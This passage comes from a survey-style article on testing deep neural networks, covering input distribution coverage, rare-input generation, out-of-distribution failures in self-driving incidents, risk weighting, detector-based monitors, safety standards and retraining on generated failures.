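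Their solution is to fit a separate curve for each network on its training data and use it to predict the fault detection rate. Testers can do this before labeling the new tests. The typical error was 18 percentage points with IDC, 17 with a measure of how far a test's neuron outputs are from those of the training data, and 9 with mutation score. Mutation score measures how many deliberately damaged copies of the network a test set can distinguish from the original. IDC therefore carries information about faults, but mutation score predicted them more accurately.

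### Generating rare inputs with CIT4DNN

Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) based a test generator, CIT4DNN, on the same kind of count. It uses a covering array, a table in which each row specifies one test as an interval for every latent dimension. Every possible triple of intervals appears in at least one row. The generator draws a vector from each row and decodes it into an image, so the resulting set covers every triple.

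To find rare inputs, the tester sets two target densities, and the latent vectors must lie in the band between the two corresponding shells. For example, in a two-dimensional latent space with four intervals per dimension, the band between densities of 0.97 and 0.99 does not overlap the four central cells, so the array omits them. If a vector drawn from a permitted cell falls outside the band, the generator uses a solver to find one that lies in both the cell and the band.

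This is far quicker than sampling at random until rare vectors appear. In the rarest band tested, between 0.9999 and 0.999999, only about one random vector in 10,000 qualifies. On MNIST, random sampling drew 1.5 billion vectors in an hour and covered 88% of the triples, while CIT4DNN covered all of them with about 16,000 vectors in 74 seconds.

The table shows how often two networks trained for the same task disagreed on the generated images. TaxiNet contains images of aircraft runways, and the Udacity images come from a driving simulator. For these two tasks, the networks disagree when their outputs have opposite signs and differ by more than 5% of the output range.

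| Dataset | Disagreements, central 99% | Disagreements, rarest band |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 768 of 14,658 (5%) | 3,145 of 16,073 (20%) |
| FashionMNIST | 4,341 of 17,777 (24%) | 4,953 of 18,366 (27%) |
| SVHN | 5,537 of 29,702 (19%) | 7,320 of 29,717 (25%) |
| TaxiNet | 1,739 of 13,504 (13%) | 2,626 of 15,446 (17%) |
| Udacity | 1,567 of 26,028 (6%) | 1,559 of 26,071 (6%) |

Dola and colleagues conclude that faults are more common among rarer inputs. Disagreements between networks did become more common on four of the five datasets, but nobody labelled the images, so the number of true failures is unknown. The two SVHN networks are both about 96% accurate, so they can disagree on at most about 8% of real test images, yet they disagreed on 19% of the generated images from the central 99% of the distribution. Some of those images may be unusually hard, but others are probably too blurred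 or ambiguous to have a correct answer.

The same problem could be worse in the rarest band, where the VAE had very few training examples. Dola and colleagues measured realism only for the central 99%, but they expect that vectors too far from the centre will produce images unlike the training data. They leave finding the safe limit to later work.

The evidence on variety is better because it doesn't depend on the VAE. On MNIST, the images were placed on maps of hand-defined features, such as a digit's brightness and orientation. A set that combined ordinary and rare vectors took under two minutes to generate and filled more cells than an improved version of DeepHyperion did in an hour. A badly drawn digit can also fill a cell, so this result doesn't show that the images are valid.

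### Measuring the outputs of a layer

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, measure coverage inside the tested network with NeuraL Coverage, which describes the distribution of a whole layer's outputs instead of treating neurons one at a time. Two test sets may activate the same neurons but differ in which neurons are active together, and a count of activated neurons would miss this difference.

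Yuan and colleagues derived NeuraL Coverage from eight design requirements, and report that using it to guide changes to inputs exposes higher-quality and more diverse errors. But the distribution it measures is that of a layer's outputs on the tests, not that of the training data. Their goal is to make these outputs more diverse, and a meaningless image could presumably do that as well as a valid one, so testers would still need a separate validity check.

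More recent work hasn't settled which measure is best. In their 2025 survey, Guo and colleagues list the link between coverage of a network's internal structure and the aims of testing as an open challenge. In 2026, Vekariya and colleagues compared seven measures as guides for fuzzing and found that they led to similar levels of coverage, even on measures the search wasn't trying to raise.

The main difference was running time. Runs guided by Latent Space Class Dispersion, which measures distance from the centre of a class in the tested network's internal representation, took about 128 minutes on average. Runs guided by the measure that divides each neuron's output range into sections took more than 52 hours. These times don't show whether either measure finds more true failures.

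### What learned features leave out

A dimension of a VAE may not correspond to anything people can name. It may mix several features, or one feature may be spread over several dimensions. Dola and colleagues found a dimension for the slant of MNIST digits but no recognisable ones in their FashionMNIST models. They argue that a measure of variety doesn't need meaningful dimensions, which seems right for an overall score. Uninterpretable dimensions are a bigger problem for a tester who learns that a triple is missing and wants to know which photographs to collect. The tester can decode a vector from that triple into an image, but one image may not show what inputs in the triple have in common.

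The score also depends heavily on the VAE. For CIFAR-10, one VAE had 11 useful dimensions and another had 63. With 20 intervals per dimension, the first gives 1.3 million triples and the second 318 million. The same random test sets also scored higher with VAEs whose vectors followed the bell curve more closely. Scores from different VAEs are therefore not comparable, and a tester could raise a score by changing the VAE without adding tests. The VAE can also lose fine detail. In the ImageNet experiment, the networks received images of 224 by 224 pixels, but the VAE was trained on copies reduced to 32 by 32.

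The most serious limitation is that the VAE and the detector learn only from the training data. IDC can require new combinations of familiar features, such as a bold, slanted digit when most bold digits in the training set are upright, but it can't require a feature that the data lacks. If every training photograph of a road was taken by day, a test set could reach 100% coverage without a single night scene, and the detector might reject any night scenes that a tester added. Dola and colleagues motivate CIT4DNN with the crash involving a white trailer against a bright sky, but their generator can produce such a scene only if the VAE has learned to.

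## Whether failures outside the training distribution matter for safety

Input Distribution Coverage discards out-of-distribution tests, so it can't show a tester that the training photographs lack night scenes. This is a problem only if failures on night scenes matter.

### The argument for discarding them

The case for ignoring these failures has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers specify a network only for inputs from its training distribution.
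2. Inputs from outside that distribution do not occur in use.
3. A wrong answer on such an input is therefore not a fault.

Dola and colleagues support the claim about specification. They point out that networks generally have no written specification, only examples of the intended behaviour, and argue that invalid tests make testing more work while adding little. Huang and colleagues support a weaker version of the claim about use. They say that many of the failures found by other methods occur very rarely in operation, so testers probably waste effort on them.

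A failure on an input outside the training distribution harms nobody if that input never occurs, though it might reveal something about other inputs. If the input occurs even once a year, whether the failure matters for safety depends on its consequences.

### What a network is specified for

The claim about specification is right about the limits of training, since a good score on held-out data is weak evidence of how a network will perform on other data. But people who use a system or encounter it rely on it to work under its stated operating conditions, which developers write without reference to the training set.

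Uber's self-driving research group tested cars in Tempe, Arizona, within limits it had set itself. The cars could drive on pre-mapped urban and rural roads at up to 45 miles per hour, at any time of day, and in most weather except heavy rain and snow. A car had to cope with any scene within those limits, whether or not its training data included similar scenes.

Bensalem and colleagues quote the slogan "data is the new specification", but they also say that developers must manage the data to keep up with changes in the operational domain. That advice only makes sense if the domain is defined separately from the data. The data are therefore incomplete if they lack something that the domain includes.

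The comparison with an ordinary function's precondition has a similar weakness. A programmer can leave the square root of a negative number undefined because the calling code can check the number first, but nobody checks a street scene before it reaches a car's camera.

### Whether unusual inputs occur

Training data are a finite sample of past conditions. Suppose one driving scene in a million contains a particular oddity. A developer who collects 100,000 scenes has about a 90% chance of collecting no example of it, but a fleet that encounters 10 million scenes a year will encounter the oddity about ten times a year.

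In December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle, with part of it sticking out into the next lane. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and nobody was hurt. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), filed with the US road safety regulator, Waymo said its software may have wrongly predicted how a vehicle towed in this position would move. Waymo called such encounters "exceptionally rare" and updated the software in all 444 affected vehicles.

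The filing is the company's own account, not an investigator's finding, and it doesn't mention training data. But it shows how a rare scene can cause the same failure across a whole fleet. When one human driver misjudges a strange load, the next may well judge it correctly, but the second Waymo car had the same software defect as the first and hit the same truck.

Ahmed and Courville had imagined a similar case in 2020, in which a new kind of vehicle moves in an unfamiliar way and a self-driving car fails to recognise it as unfamiliar. They called the scenario contrived.

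### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). The table shows how the software classified her.

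| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
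| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history, so it kept treating the woman walking across the road as a new object with no past movement. A test generator that checks one image at a time could have found the wrong classifications, but not the effect of losing the history.

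When the software finally predicted a collision, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms, and relied on the human operator to step in during emergencies. The operator had been looking down towards her phone. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 39 miles per hour.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. It also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the software's limitations, including its inability to classify a pedestrian crossing away from an intersection and predict her path. These findings concern the whole system and do not support blaming a neural network alone.

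The findings also do not show that the scene was out-of-distribution, because the NTSB describes the detection software's sensors, classes and path predictions but not its training data. They do show that the scene fell within Uber's own limits, since the road was dry and had street lighting, the car was on a mapped route, and Uber allowed testing at night.

According to the final report, the software gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no explicit goal, but it could still predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. In this crash it never classified the woman as one. Press coverage made this gap in the software sound more complete than it was. Fortune (2019) quoted an earlier investigation document, which stated that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

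### Why not every generated failure counts

Ahmed and Courville argue for taking unusual inputs seriously. They say that if we accept that a network may be less sure of an object because its surroundings are new, we are preferring a biased network. On this view, any image that people can still recognise is a fair test.

An unusual image can also expose a fault that affects ordinary ones. When Dunn and colleagues changed the sky in an image, a classifier switched its label from "palace" to "castle". This showed that the classifier relied on the weather, which could also affect how it labels photographs of palaces on cloudy days.

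But this argument doesn't show that all generated failures matter for safety, because many of the inputs can't occur. For example, a lens doesn't produce faint noise that happens to match one network's weaknesses, and lenders don't receive applications whose instalment contradicts the interest rate.

Some inputs have no correct answer. Bensalem and colleagues include this problem when they divide a network's error into a part that better training could remove, a part that a better network design could remove, and the Bayes error, which no classifier can avoid. The Bayes error is above zero when, for example, people disagree about an image's label. A generator that collects such images measures the ambiguity of the task.

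An input with no correct label may still have a correct action. In a white-out, an inspection system can warn that the image is unusable. A faulty camera may produce static, and a car should then stop relying on that camera. Tests like these are useful if the expected output is a warning, but useless if it is the seed's label.

Checking failures also takes time, as Dola and colleagues stress. Byun and Rayadurgam needed 28 minutes to check 1,000 digits, or about 1.7 seconds each. At that speed, checking the 1.5 million corner cases Vekariya and colleagues reported would take about 700 hours, and a driving scene takes longer to judge than a digit. This is a good reason to sample or rank failures, but not to drop the unusual ones, since an unusual scene doesn't necessarily take longer to check than an ordinary one.

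### Weighing failures by frequency and harm

Reliability engineers have a tool for ranking. An operational profile lists the probabilities with which different inputs occur in actual use. Bensalem and colleagues take the notion from a 1993 article by J. D. Musa on software reliability, and use it to define a network's error as

G = Σ 1{N(x) ≠ f(x)} × O(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. N(x) is the network's answer, f(x) is the correct one, and O(x) is the probability that x occurs in operation. The term 1{…} equals 1 when the network is wrong and 0 otherwise. For a given profile, G equals the "probability of failure on demand" in IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems.

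G counts every failure equally, but mistaking a van for a lorry may change nothing about how a car drives, while missing a pedestrian may kill her. A safety estimate therefore needs a third factor. With inputs grouped into types, it becomes

risk = Σ (frequency of the type) × (failure rate on the type) × (harm per failure)

The table shows this sum worked out for an imaginary fleet over one year. All the figures are invented, and the unit of harm is one dented bumper.

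| Type of scene | Encounters | Failure rate | Harm per failure | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary daytime traffic | 10,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 100 |
| Rain | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
| Pedestrian crossing a dark road away from a crosswalk | 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Pickup on tow at an angle | 10 | 9 in 10 | 2 | 18 |
| Noise tuned to fool this network | 0 | 1 in 1 | 100 | 0 |

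The pedestrian scenes make up fewer than one in 10,000 encounters but 96% of the risk. However, 200 of the fleet's 259 failures happen in ordinary traffic or rain. The fleet has about 11 million encounters, so it fails roughly once in 42,500. The tuned noise fools the network every time but adds no risk because it never occurs. The pickup scenes also have a very high failure rate, but they add little risk because they are rare and their failures do little damage.

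The frequencies are hard to estimate, and the training data help least where the answer matters most. If a type of scene is missing from 100,000 randomly collected scenes, we can say with 95% confidence only that it makes up less than about 3 in 100,000. For this fleet, that allows up to 330 encounters a year. If the pedestrian scenes were that common, their risk would be 1,650, still far more than everything else in the table combined. Yet a density model trained on those 100,000 scenes would give the pedestrian scenes a very low score.

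Huang and colleagues use a similar sum for what they call global robustness. They divide the inputs into small regions, estimate how often the network is right within each, and weight each estimate by the region's probability under a model of the training data. The sum doesn't account for harm. It is a good measure of performance on data like the training data, but as an estimate of risk it would give almost no weight to a night scene missing from that data.

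Bensalem and colleagues also describe work by Dong, Zhao and others that estimates reliability from data collected in operation, which is closer to what the sum requires. They defend a "probabilistic" view of safety against a "binary" one. In the binary view, engineers establish the boundary of what a system can do and then trust the system within that boundary. They say this may hold for simple systems, but the boundary blurs for systems that contain neural networks. The argument for discarding out-of-distribution failures resembles the binary view, with the training distribution as the boundary.

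Test generators can help estimate a network's failure rate on a type of scene if they sample scenes of that type at random. If the network handles 300 of these scenes correctly, the rate is probably below about 1%. A search for wrong answers can prove that the rate is above zero, but it gives little indication of how far above.

### When somebody chooses the input

The sum uses a fixed frequency for each scene, but an attacker can change how often a scene occurs. The tuned noise has a frequency of zero only as long as nobody tries to fool the network. If an attacker inserted it 100 times a year, its risk would be 100 × 1 × 100 = 10,000, about twice the total for all the other scenes.

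Security tests should cover the inputs an attacker can produce, and the training distribution is no guide to what those are. Pei and colleagues tested malware detectors by adding entries to an app's manifest. Perhaps no benign app has ever contained that combination of entries, but a malware author who discovers that it evades detection can use it in every app.

The same failure can matter for one system and not for another. Misreading a digit because of faint noise hardly matters for a machine that sorts post, unless someone profits from misdirected letters. It could matter a lot for a bank that reads cheque amounts from images that customers upload, since a customer could profit from altering the image.

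### Putting a detector in front of the network

Dola and colleagues sketch, in a few lines, a "defensive" design that puts a network behind an out-of-distribution detector, and they leave it to future work. They suggest that the rule of thumb from ordinary software that higher-coverage tests are better would then hold again, because tests of unfamiliar inputs would exercise the detector.

The design changes the role of unusual tests. The detector should catch them, and a fallback must then take over. The table shows the possible outcomes.

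| Network's answer | Detector accepts the input | Detector rejects the input |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Normal operation | Needless use of the fallback |
| Wrong | Undetected failure | The fallback has to cope |
| No right answer exists | The system acts on a meaningless answer | The fallback has to cope |

Whether this reduces risk depends on the fallback as much as on the detector. Let p be the network's failure rate on some type of scene, d the share of those scenes that the detector rejects, and q the failure rate of the fallback. If the detector's verdict has nothing to do with whether the network is right, the combined failure rate is

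(1 − d) × p + d × q

In the imaginary fleet, the failure rate p is 5% for pedestrians on dark roads. If the detector rejects 60% of these scenes and the fallback fails on 1% of the rejected scenes, the combined rate is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 1% = 2.6%, and the risk falls from 5,000 to 2,600. If the fallback fails on 10% of the rejected scenes, the combined rate is 8%, which is worse than the 5% without a detector.

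The Tempe car had a class for unknown objects, but its software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. The fallback was a human operator, whom the system did not alert when the emergency began. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also described the operator's long distraction as typical of automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

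Remote staff can also make mistakes. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to preliminary NTSB findings reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. A school bus is not an unusual input, but the case shows that a system can correctly ask for help and still do the wrong thing. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reported in November that federal regulators were investigating whether a later software fix had worked, because reports of such incidents had continued.

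A system can also fail to ask a human to take over. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that the US road safety regulator opened an investigation in 2024 after crashes in which Tesla's self-driving feature did not alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. The regulator has since moved the investigation to a stage that could lead to a recall, but has not reached a finding.

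False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. Stocco and colleagues' SelfOracle raised false alarms in 0.3% of three-second windows at its stricter setting and 4.2% at its looser one. With 1,200 such windows in an hour, a driver would get three or four false alarms an hour at the stricter setting and about 50 at the looser one.

The rarity of unfamiliar inputs makes this worse. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly rejects 1% of the rest. More than 99% of its alarms are then false. Ahmed and Courville avoid AUROC, the usual score for detectors, because it hides this effect. They also assume that catching rare anomalies matters more than avoiding false alarms, which is reasonable for a tool that refers a possible new species to an expert, but less so for a car that brakes on a motorway at each alarm.

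Bensalem and colleagues propose a monitor that relies on the network's past decisions instead of a density model. It works as follows:

1. Record the network's internal features for inputs on which the correct answer is known.
2. Group similar inputs, and draw a box around each group in the space of features.
3. Mark each box as positive if it represents good decisions and negative if it represents bad ones.
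4. Accept a new decision if its features fall in a positive box, and reject it if they fall in a negative one.

The number of known inputs in a box then gives a statistical limit on the error rate there. Suppose a box holds 1,000 randomly drawn inputs and the network got all of them right. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the suggested formulas, then guarantees with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 3.9%. Guaranteeing an error rate below 0.01% with the same formula would take about 150 million inputs in the box. Sharper formulas need fewer when there are no errors, but still about 30,000.

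These limits hold only if new inputs come from the same source as the recorded ones. They don't cover scenes unlike anything in the boxes, so the monitor still needs a fallback for inputs outside every box. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the separate limits into one guarantee to future work. They also note that a monitor could make the network perfectly safe by rejecting every input, but the network would then be useless.

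### What the safety standards ask for

Traditional safety standards such as IEC 61508 and its counterpart for cars, ISO 26262, cover hazards caused by equipment malfunctions. Bensalem and colleagues explain that a system can also be dangerous without malfunctioning, because its performance is limited or its specification is incomplete. ISO 21448, the standard for the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, covers these hazards. One example is a network that misreads an unusual scene while its hardware and software are working as built.

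ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Under the standard, developers should reduce known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. A rule that discards every test unlike the training data is hard to reconcile with that search. A scene missing from the training data may well be one the developers never thought of, and generating tests is one of the easier ways to find it.

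Two newer documents deal with machine learning directly. AMLAS, a 2021 method from University of York researchers for building safety arguments, has developers set requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of their data. Developers judge completeness against the operating domain, so if the domain includes night driving, the data must include night scenes. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including hazards from an AI component's inadequate outputs as well as from errors in building it.

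None of this guidance specifies which generated images a tester should keep. Bensalem and colleagues complained in 2023 that the existing standards and guidelines offered only high-level principles and left the methods to interpretation. A developer who follows them still has to estimate how often each kind of scene occurs and how much harm a failure would do.

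## Retraining on generated failures

Testing papers often end with a repair step, in which developers add the failing inputs to the training set, each with its seed's label, and retrain the network. Pei and colleagues reported in 2017 that this improved classification accuracy by up to 3%. Besides wasting developers' time during testing, invalid inputs can make the network worse if they are used for retraining.

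There are several ways to retrain. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, distinguish three:

- *Adversarial retraining* joins the generated inputs to the original training set and trains on both.
- *Adversarial fine-tuning* trains on ordinary data first and then on generated inputs alone.
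- *Adversarial training* creates new failing inputs continuously during training, and takes roughly 8 to 10 times as much computing as normal training.

### How invalid inputs do harm

Retraining on generated inputs can teach a network wrong answers. In Riccio and Tonella's study, only 58% of the valid digits that SINVAD generated from 5s still showed a 5. If a developer adds 1,000 such digits to the training set as 5s, about 420 of them will have the wrong label. The network probably classified many of those 420 correctly, so retraining would teach it to misclassify them.

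MNIST has 60,000 training images, so 420 wrong labels make up only 0.7% of the enlarged set. But all 420 are labelled 5, and about 5,400 of the original images are 5s, so 6.5% of the images labelled 5 would show some other digit. The later rounds of adversarial fine-tuning use only generated inputs, so 42% of their labels would be wrong.

Correctly labelled inputs can also do harm if they never occur in use. Training minimises an average error, which for n ordinary and m generated inputs is

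L = (n × L_ordinary + m × L_generated) / (n + m)

Adding 10,000 generated images to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 gives the generated images a sixth of the weight in training. A network with enough parameters may fit both groups. Otherwise it loses some accuracy on real images as it improves on generated ones.

### Sorting failures before retraining

In *Cats are not fish*, Berend, Xie and colleagues (2020) studied whether developers should select failures by distribution before retraining. They used 42 networks, 451 experimental configurations and 1.2 million test inputs. They compared five out-of-distribution detectors and used the best one to sort tests made with eight kinds of image change and six coverage criteria. Some changes and criteria were more likely than others to produce out-of-distribution tests. Distribution-aware retraining beat retraining that ignored the distribution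 by up to 21.5%. This figure compares two retrained networks, so it doesn't show how much either improved on the original.

*Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing* (Berend, 2021) describes a smaller follow-up on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The detector, Outlier Exposure, learns from an extra set of unrelated images and classifies an input as out-of-distribution if its score exceeds that of 99% of the training data. The table shows how many failures the testing process found with and without the detector, under neuron coverage and the measure that divides each neuron's output range into sections.

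| Dataset | Coverage measure | Failures without detector | Failures with detector | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Neuron coverage | 24,646 | 10,983 | 55.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Sections | 3,656 | 3,299 | 9.8% |
| MNIST | Neuron coverage | 12,332 | 10,757 | 12.8% |
| MNIST | Sections | 2,395 | 2,210 | 7.7% |

Berend treats the reduction as the share of failures that are out-of-distribution, which would leave 45% to 92% in-distribution. But the columns seem to come from separate runs, because the number of correctly classified tests rose slightly with the detector in one MNIST setting, and filtering a single run could not add tests. The detector also keeps out-of-distribution images from becoming new seeds, so part of the reduction may be failures the tool never generated.

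Berend added 10,000 failures to the original training set and tested the retrained network on 2,000 other failures from the same testing tools. The network retrained on in-distribution failures was 10.05% more accurate than one retrained on randomly chosen failures. Retraining on out-of-distribution failures alone reduced accuracy by 54.62% on average.

The 54.62% drop must be relative to another retrained network, because the 2,000 scoring images are all failures and the original network presumably gets nearly all of them wrong. The experiment did not measure accuracy on ordinary photographs. The result also depends on the mix of scoring images. If most of them were in-distribution, the network retrained on similar images had an advantage.

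The comparison doesn't separate the two kinds of harm either. The tool may have changed the out-of-distribution failures most, which would make them the most likely to no longer match their original labels. If wrong labels caused the drop, developers should check labels instead of discarding unfamiliar images. *DistXplore* (2023), which presents a tool for testing and improving networks, makes the related objection that distribution-aware methods miss out-of-distribution data that may also be valid. Correctly labelled night scenes would be one example for a network trained only on daytime driving.

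### Failures from distribution-aware generators

Huang and colleagues compared failures from their hierarchical method, which makes small changes to probable but fragile seeds, with failures from four other methods. They fine-tuned networks on 500, 5,000 or 50,000 failures, then measured accuracy on the ordinary test set and on 10,000 new generated failures, weighted by how probable their seeds were. The table shows the results for SVHN.

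| Source of failures | Test set, 500 added | Test set, 50,000 added | New failures, 500 added | New failures, 50,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 93.3% | 63.8% | 46.4% | 70.1% |
| Coverage-guided | 94.1% | 76.4% | 16.2% | 56.6% |
| Joint objective | 94.8% | 72.2% | 11.2% | 18.2% |
| Latent-space search | 92.1% | 78.2% | 12.2% | 24.0% |
| Hierarchical | 93.9% | 80.6% | 51.2% | 91.3% |

The hierarchical method did best on the new failures by a wide margin, and with 50,000 failures it also preserved the most accuracy on ordinary inputs. But even with this method, the error rate on ordinary house numbers rose from 6% to 19%, so the repair would harm a system that reads unaltered house numbers.

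Wrong labels probably don't explain this, because the hierarchical method's changes are too small to turn one digit into another. The network still classified 94% of its training images correctly, so it seems to have overfitted. On MNIST, an easier task, the same procedure lowered test accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points as the number of failures rose from 500 to 50,000.

The new failures also favour the hierarchical method. Huang and colleagues describe them as on-distribution, which is the kind their method aims to produce. The new failures also came from the same 10,000 validation seeds as the fine-tuning failures, so a network may have trained on a close copy of an image on which it was later scored.

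### When unrealistic inputs help

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the effect of training on invalid inputs depends on the task. They trained classifiers on unrealistic attacks and tested them against realistic ones, whose results could exist as real sentences, network traffic or programs. The realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per example, so training on unrealistic ones would save time if it worked well enough.

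For text, the unrealistic attack replaces characters, as in "pKorly executed comedy", and the realistic attack, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms. Dyrmishi and colleagues also tested the classifiers against PWWS, another synonym attack, which they had not used in training. For botnet traffic, which comes from networks of hijacked computers, the unrealistic attack, PGD, produced no records that followed the rules of network traffic. All records from the realistic attack, FENCE, followed them. For malware, the realistic attack, AIMED, altered actual program files and ran them to check that they still worked.

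The table shows accuracy under the realistic attack. The last two columns differ only in the kind of attack used to generate the extra training examples.

| Task | Scored against | No extra training | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News topics | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |
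| Botnet traffic (Neris) | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Rbot) | FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Virut) | FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Retraining on unrealistic examples gave roughly a third to a half of the benefit of retraining on realistic ones for text, all of the benefit for botnet traffic, and almost none for malware. Generating four times as many unrealistic examples didn't help on text or malware.

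The botnet result may be less impressive than it looks, because Dyrmishi and colleagues attacked only botnet traffic, and a detector that flagged everything as a botnet would also score 100%. They report ordinary performance as AUROC, which does not depend on the detector's threshold and so would not reveal excessive flagging. But AUROC fell less with the unrealistic examples. On the Virut data, it dropped from 80.0% to 78.8% with PGD, which produces unrealistic examples, and to 71.9% with FENCE, which produces realistic ones.

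The malware experiment also included a search that obeys domain rules. All of its examples satisfied the rules, but accuracy after training on them was 75.8%, slightly lower than before. The malware classifier was a random forest, which lacks the gradients PGD needs, so Dyrmishi and colleagues attacked a separate neural network trained on the same data. This may partly explain why PGD's examples didn't help.

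Their own explanation is that unrealistic examples help when they resemble realistic ones in two ways. One is the direction of the change, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The other is what they call aggressiveness:

aggressiveness = D(x, x̂) / D(x, x_nn)

D is distance, x is the original input, x̂ is the altered one, and x_nn is the nearest real input that the classifier correctly assigns to the attacker's target class. In the malware experiment, the similarity was only 0.39, and the aggressiveness was 0.02 for PGD and 42.26 for AIMED. On botnet traffic, the similarity ranged from 0.88 to 0.97, and both attacks mostly changed the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one port.

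This explanation fits malware well but doesn't explain why text and botnet traffic differ. The similarities for text were 0.89 and 0.92, about the same as for botnet traffic, and the two text attacks were closer in aggressiveness than the two botnet attacks usually were. Dyrmishi and colleagues add that the synonym attack's examples were more spread out than those from the character swaps, which left some weak areas uncovered. With only three tasks, the explanation is a reasonable hypothesis, so a developer would still have to try unrealistic examples on a small scale to see if they help.

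### Images from GANs and diffusion models

Three 2025 studies retrained networks on images from generative models, and each reports an improvement.

Attaoui and Pastore (2025), in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, tested a network that labels each pixel of a Mars photograph as a type of terrain, such as sand, soil or bedrock. Their tool, ORBIT, uses a GAN to make simulator images look realistic, and searches for failures without knowing the correct answer. One version flips the image and checks whether the network's labels flip with it. Retraining on images from any of its four search criteria beat a random approach, and the flipping version did as well as an older tool that uses correct labels. This is good evidence that the search helps. Retraining still needs a correct label for every pixel, so ORBIT removes the need for labels only during the search.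 The Mars simulator could supply these labels, but many simulators can't.

*DILLEMA* (2025) combines diffusion and language models to create altered images. Retraining on these images increased accuracy on the generated ImageNet tests by 52.27% and on the original test suite by 20.19%. On SHIFT, a simulated driving dataset, the pixel-labelling score rose from 72.5% to 80.3% on generated images and from 85.3% to 88.8% on the originals.

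The ImageNet gain on original images is suspiciously large. The model was ResNet18, a small network that normally classifies about 70% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. A gain of 20 points would put it near 90%, and even a relative gain of 20% would put it at 84%, a level that usually requires a much larger network. Perhaps the starting network was unusually weak, or the test suite was easier than the standard one. Comparing the retrained network with one retrained for the same 90 rounds on the original data alone would show how much of the gain came from the new images.

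*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) presents ARGUS, a tool that generated failures for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. Fine-tuning on these failures for 10 rounds improved accuracy on the ordinary test sets. In a control group, adding 1,000 ordinary images from the test set made accuracy fluctuate without a noticeable gain. This suggests that the generated images helped more than the same number of ordinary ones. That conclusion holds only if ARGUS did not start from the images later used to measure accuracy. Otherwise, the network trained on variations of its test images.

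### How to score a retrained network

Testing a retrained network on new inputs from the same generator shows whether it has learned to handle that generator. The network may have learned the generator's artifacts, such as a faint texture that a VAE leaves in its images. Both *DILLEMA* experiments show larger gains on generated images than on original ones. In the SVHN experiment, accuracy on generated failures rose while accuracy on real images fell.

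With wrong labels, a worse network can get a higher score of this kind. The SINVAD digits, for example, all started from a 5. If 1,000 of the valid ones were labeled 5 and used as a test, a network that read every digit as people do would score 58%, while one that had learned to call everything a 5 would score 100%. The developer would wrongly conclude that retraining had worked.

A fair evaluation needs at least three things:

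- **Fresh real data.** The images should come from actual use if possible, and include the conditions that the retraining was meant to fix. An ordinary test set shows whether retraining did damage, but it may contain no examples of a rare condition.
- **A different generator.** The text experiments did this by training on TextFooler and scoring on PWWS. Dunn and colleagues' hardened networks show why it matters, because they did well on pixel-level tests and badly on changes to larger features. People should check the labels of these tests too.
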